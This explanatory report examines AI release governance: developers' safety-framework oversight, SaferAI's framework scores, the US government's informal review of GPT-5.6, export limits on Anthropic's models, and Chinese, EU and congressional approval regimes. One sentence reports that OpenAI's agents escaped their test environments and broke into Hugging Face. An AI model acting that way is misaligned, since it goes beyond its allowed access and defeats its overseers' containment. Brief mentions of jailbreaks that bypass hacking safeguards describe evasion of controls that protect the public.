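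Some of Alphabet's directors sit with senior managers on Google's AGI Futures Council. According to Google, the council offers "perspectives and recommendations" on long-term matters, so it has no vote on a launch. Before Gemini 3's release in November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had early access and firms including Apollo Research assessed the model, but Google made the decision to release it. Alphabet's directors could presumably use their general authority over the company to order management to hold a model back. Google has not described any procedure for submitting launches to them beforehand, and nobody else outside management has a documented power to stop a Gemini release.

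### What twelve written policies promise

Google DeepMind's arrangement is fairly typical. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each policy from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped one of the twelve, G42, write its policy.

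No policy scored well overall. Anthropic's came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI's second with 33, and the median was 18. On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, Google DeepMind's scored 12 per cent, ahead of only Magic's and Cohere's.

The survey found oversight by a board risk committee at only three companies: OpenAI, Naver and Anthropic. It counted Anthropic even though the company scored just 25 per cent and its policy designated no such committee. Anthropic's board approved the policy and received reports on models. Anthropic was also the only company with a clear oversight body beyond its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

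| Developer | Board risk committee | Body beyond the board | Changes since the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | *Preparedness Framework* unchanged; a narrower *Frontier Governance Framework* added in May 2026 |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | New policy in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | New policy in February 2026, revised several times |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | New version in April 2026, which still names no reviewing body |

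These scores measure how fully a policy describes oversight, not how much power the overseer has. OpenAI and Naver both scored 90 per cent, but OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse a decision management has already made, while Naver's gives the board or its risk committee the final decision. The survey graded only the companies' safety frameworks, so OpenAI's score does not reflect the MOU.

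Anthropic's scores are the most out of date, because the researchers graded version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the changes to the trust's role. Anthropic's board has since gained a safety and risk committee, so in a new survey the board might score higher and the trust might score differently.

A high score doesn't show that a company follows its policy, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges. A company with careful reviews and a vague policy would score badly, and Google DeepMind may be an example. It could not get credit for its Launch Review forum because Google described the forum in a separate report. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers evidence such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while SaferAI's researchers, who looked only at the policies, put Meta slightly ahead.

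### Naver, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, came closest to giving its directors the right to approve releases. The survey quotes its original policy as having "the board (or the risk management committee)" make the final decisions "on the matter". The scope of that wording is unclear, but if it covered every risky release, management would have needed the directors' agreement to launch such a model.

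The rest of the policy gave the directors few standards for judging a model. Naver promised to evaluate models every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, which would at least have given the directors regular evidence. But Naver scored zero for describing how it would keep model weights secure and only 10 per cent overall. SaferAI's researchers suggest that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious rules because they face less pressure to apply them. That could be true of Naver, whose board is not known to have stopped a model.

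Naver published its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* on 7 July 2026. According to the Korean outlet Edaily, the original 2024 framework dealt with the risks of models, while the new one focuses on the services people use. The survey's 90 per cent figure applies only to the original framework.

The Meta policy that the researchers graded refers to a leadership team that makes risk decisions, and it scored 10 per cent or less for board oversight. Meta committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but its threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model could already enable the same scenario, the rule might not stop Meta's.

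The conduct of xAI, Musk's AI company, shows why written policies need to be checked against what developers do. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document much like a system card, although it had promised to share the results of its safety tests. The model's results on hacking tests exceeded the risk thresholds in xAI's draft policy. The final policy, published in August, omitted those thresholds. It also replaced a commitment to let outsiders test the company's safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" show some outsiders unredacted documents. No outside body had to approve the release, so none of this counts as a bypass, but a body with an approval right could have asked about the thresholds before the launch.

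Microsoft's policy for its own models is clearer about who is responsible. It delegates risk decisions to named groups of senior executives and subjects the policy to independent internal audit. Auditors can discover that a team skipped a review, though usually after the fact. The survey found little or no role for a board risk committee.

Microsoft and OpenAI both scored zero for an oversight body beyond the board of directors, although both had told the British government about the DSB in 2023. The researchers read only the safety frameworks, so the DSB may still be operating. But an employee of either company who used those documents to plan a launch would apparently not learn that a joint board might have to approve it.

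## Government review of GPT-5.6 and the legal power to block a release

Most developers' policies leave release decisions to management, but in June 2026 OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. The model went first to about 20 organisations that officials had cleared, then to the public two weeks later, after government testing. No law required OpenAI to wait. China and the European Union have laws that can keep an AI service off the market, and three proposals in Congress would create a similar power in the United States.

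### An executive order and an export ban

The Commerce Department was already testing some companies' models. In May it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review.

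Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the order also has no criteria for choosing partners.

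Ten days later, without using this process, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. It described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign.

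Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that the department lifted the restrictions around the start of July, after Anthropic added safeguards. The restrictions were still in force when the government approached OpenAI.

### What the government asked of OpenAI

The White House science office and the National Cyber Director's staff asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

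The June order had put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the review. It gave the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary only a consulting role. But the process did not exist yet, so the officials who dealt with OpenAI were improvising.

It is not entirely clear how much say officials had over individual customers. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). Publicly, OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation had been "shared with the government" (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The company told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent names and the government gave feedback (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). All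 three accounts can be true if that feedback could include rejecting a customer. A rejected customer would be the best evidence of the officials' power, but no such case has become public.

OpenAI opened the limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 partners and that Amazon's Bedrock platform was one way to reach the model. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives about the same number of partners and notes that OpenAI did not name them.

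### What officials tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, examined the model. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source confirmed that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI announced that night that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July.

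CAISI's tests are not public, but the government said it was concerned about cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not turn them into a complete attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical threshold. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that defeat a model's safeguards in many situations. A jailbreak had caused Anthropic's trouble two weeks earlier, and Axios' source said the administration wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards. CAISI therefore probably tested GPT-5.6's safeguards as well as its capabilities.

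The review may also have changed the product. Altman spoke of "many changes" after the talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

How much the request delayed OpenAI is less clear. The public waited 13 days after the preview began, but Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by people before the general launch, so some of the wait might have happened anyway.

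Like a veto over release, the review could also miss what a company's models do during internal testing. While CAISI was testing GPT-5.6, OpenAI's agents were already escaping from their test environments, and they broke into Hugging Face less than a week after the launch was approved. There is no public sign that the officials reviewing the launch knew about any of this.

### How a request became an approval right

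A White House official objected to the term "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official said the June order bars any mandatory licensing or clearance of AI models.

The text of the order is narrower than that. Its section on frontier models may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, but another section preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on such authority when it wrote to Anthropic. The official was right that OpenAI needed no permission under the order, but the order did not protect the company from an export ban.

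On paper, the review process did not even give the government the power to halt GPT-5.6, and OpenAI could have launched if officials had said nothing. In practice, OpenAI treated their silence as a no and waited, as it would have if it had needed their approval, because of the possible consequences of going ahead.

Nobody has published what consequences OpenAI would have faced for refusing, and no official is known to have threatened the company. The obvious risk was a letter like the one Anthropic received, which could have cut off OpenAI's foreign customers and foreign staff from the model. If OpenAI, like Anthropic, had been unable to separate them from everyone else, it might have had to withdraw the model in the US too. Ignoring such a letter would have been dangerous because wilful violations of US export law can lead to prison. OpenAI could have sued, but the case would probably have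 lasted much longer than the preview.

Compared with that, a few weeks of limited access was a minor setback. The Information reported that Altman told staff this was the best path to releasing the model widely as soon as possible. OpenAI gave the same reason in its public statement, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It did not mention the SSC. The committee had a contractual right of some kind over OpenAI's releases, but the only outside body publicly known to have delayed GPT-5.6 had no formal right to do so.

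An informal approval leaves little to examine afterwards. No rule required the government's agreement, so OpenAI would not have bypassed one by launching to everyone on 26 June. Since the White House denies approving anything, there is no decision for a rejected company to appeal or for Congress to ask about.

### Whether the export ban was lawful

The government's leverage over OpenAI depended partly on the Commerce Department's power to privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has used this power fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The power may not cover chatbots, because a customer who sends a prompt to Claude, for example, receives an answer and not the model itself.

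Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. In 2016 the department said that potential access alone is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Fable's users never see the model's weights or code, so using it looks more like using a cloud service than receiving controlled technology.

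The department's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access may therefore give away some of what the weights contain. Anthropic itself has warned about this. The *Review* answers by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is good, although distillation may be far more practical than reconstructing source code.

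The letter was also broader than one of the rules that the department cited. That rule concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June. The government had a stronger case for controlling the weights themselves, which Anthropic's foreign employees might handle.

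A court might therefore have overturned the order, but that prospect would have been little help to OpenAI in June. Anthropic had already had to take its models offline, and the government can use a legal power to hold up a launch long before a judge rejects it.

### Arguments for and against government approval

The government has information that no company committee can get. For example, intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are looking for better hacking tools and which American systems those groups have already entered. The tests under the June order are classified, so a developer could not run all of them itself.

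Officials also don't earn more if a model sells well. In this respect they are better placed than the DSB, where each company profits from the other's models, or the SSC, most of whose members are also directors of OpenAI's business. A government can hold every American developer to the same standard. This would remove the strongest commercial argument against delay, that a careful company falls behind a careless one, but only if officials treat companies alike.

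Critics doubt that they do. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told *Fortune* that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained of an "informal" regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Roytburg and Nolan reported critics' warning that officials could decide which companies reach the market, with no published criteria and no way for rejected companies to appeal. Officials have political allies and enemies, and they want the United States to stay ahead of China, even though they may have no share in the profits.

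Government policy can also change quickly. On its first day in office, the same administration rescinded a requirement that companies submit safety tests to the government, which it considered too burdensome.

Altman's objection was more limited. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he did not like "the government picking the customers", according to teiss. This distinction is sensible, because early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage. It is harder to maintain when the model is good at hacking, because choosing who gets it first is itself a safeguard. If the people who maintain banks' and hospitals' systems get the model first, they can fix flaws before attackers can look for them. OpenAI argued that restricting access also keeps the model from defenders who need it, and limiting access to only 20 partners surely did. Publishing criteria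 for choosing the partners would answer much of Altman's objection while still giving defenders a head start.

### Reviews after GPT-5.6

The administration finished its framework in early August but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) covered the reaction to that decision. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

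There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that had seen the questions could train a model to pass them, and the questions might give attackers ideas. The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker, because the White House could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can contest it without revealing the tests.

The framework also exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). These models were less capable than the best American ones at the time, and the administration did not want heavy rules to give China the lead. But a company cannot recall published weights, so review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability, and the exemption will be harder to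 justify as open models improve.

Astra is the clearest later case. The administration reviewed it before its September launch. Axios reported that Altman called the review a "productive process", but Lutnick was interviewing him when he said it, so the compliment carries little weight. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra or other companies' later models went through the same review. No release is known to have skipped it, but this is weak evidence that none did, because the government does not appear to publish a list of the models it has examined, and a company that stayed out of a voluntary process would not have broken any rule.

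### Registration in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in effect since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Models that a company uses only internally are exempt.

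Although the rules call the second step a "filing", in practice the regulator examines the application, and the service stays closed to the general public until registration is complete. Baidu, for example, introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after the authorities had cleared it. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

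Chinese regulators thus have a legal right to approve or reject a model, and their criteria are partly public. A 2024 technical standard requires a provider to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. A provider can therefore estimate in advance whether it will pass, which OpenAI could not do in June. But the rules also require content to uphold "core socialist values", and many of the risks in the standard are political rather than safety-related.

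A provider that breaks the rules faces penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### Ireland and the delay of Bard

The Irish Data Protection Commission delayed the launch of an AI product in June 2023, although there was no licensing system for such products. Google had told the commission it planned to launch Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, in the European Union that week. The commission supervises Google's handling of personal data for the whole union because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. The commission said it had received neither a detailed briefing nor an assessment of Bard's effects on people's privacy. Google postponed the launch.

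Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must assess the effects before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. It has to consult the regulator beforehand only if a high risk would remain despite its precautions. The regulator can still order it to stop, and a company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 20 million euros, whichever is higher. The commission could therefore halt the processing but had no right to approve it beforehand.

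It does not seem to have needed a formal order. A few months earlier, Italy's regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Google could see from this what an order could do, just as OpenAI could from Anthropic's case in 2026. Unlike OpenAI, Google could look up which duty it was supposed to have met, who could punish it and by how much, and it could have challenged an order in court.

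Bard launched in the European Union on 13 July 2023, after Google had given users more information and control over their data. Google agreed to send the commission a report three months after the launch. The delay was unrelated to the dangers covered by OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's risk thresholds. A privacy regulator could not have used these powers against a model that was good at designing weapons but handled personal data lawfully.

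| Case | Trigger | If the government is silent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 in the United States | Officials' concern about hacking ability | The company may launch, though OpenAI waited | None stated |
| Anthropic's models in the United States | A letter from the Commerce Department | No access for foreign nationals without a licence | Civil and criminal penalties under export law |
| Public generative AI in China | A service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | The service stays closed to the public | Penalties under data laws, or suspension |
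| Bard in the European Union | Processing of personal data that puts people's rights at high risk | The company may usually launch | An order to stop, and fines of up to 4 per cent of turnover |

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would give this power to a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on when it could act.

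Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to China's system in its timing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator did not answer, the developer could not release the model.

Representative Lori Trahan, who questioned OpenAI about the DSB in 2024, wrote the FRONTIER Act. The act would also allow the government to block dangerous models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. A developer could therefore be almost as unsure about what it had to do to pass as OpenAI was in June, although the regulator's power would at least come from a statute.

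The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn about a model long before its launch, so the regulator would depend less on the company to disclose upcoming models. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, developers would release several more generations of models before the regulator could use most of its powers.
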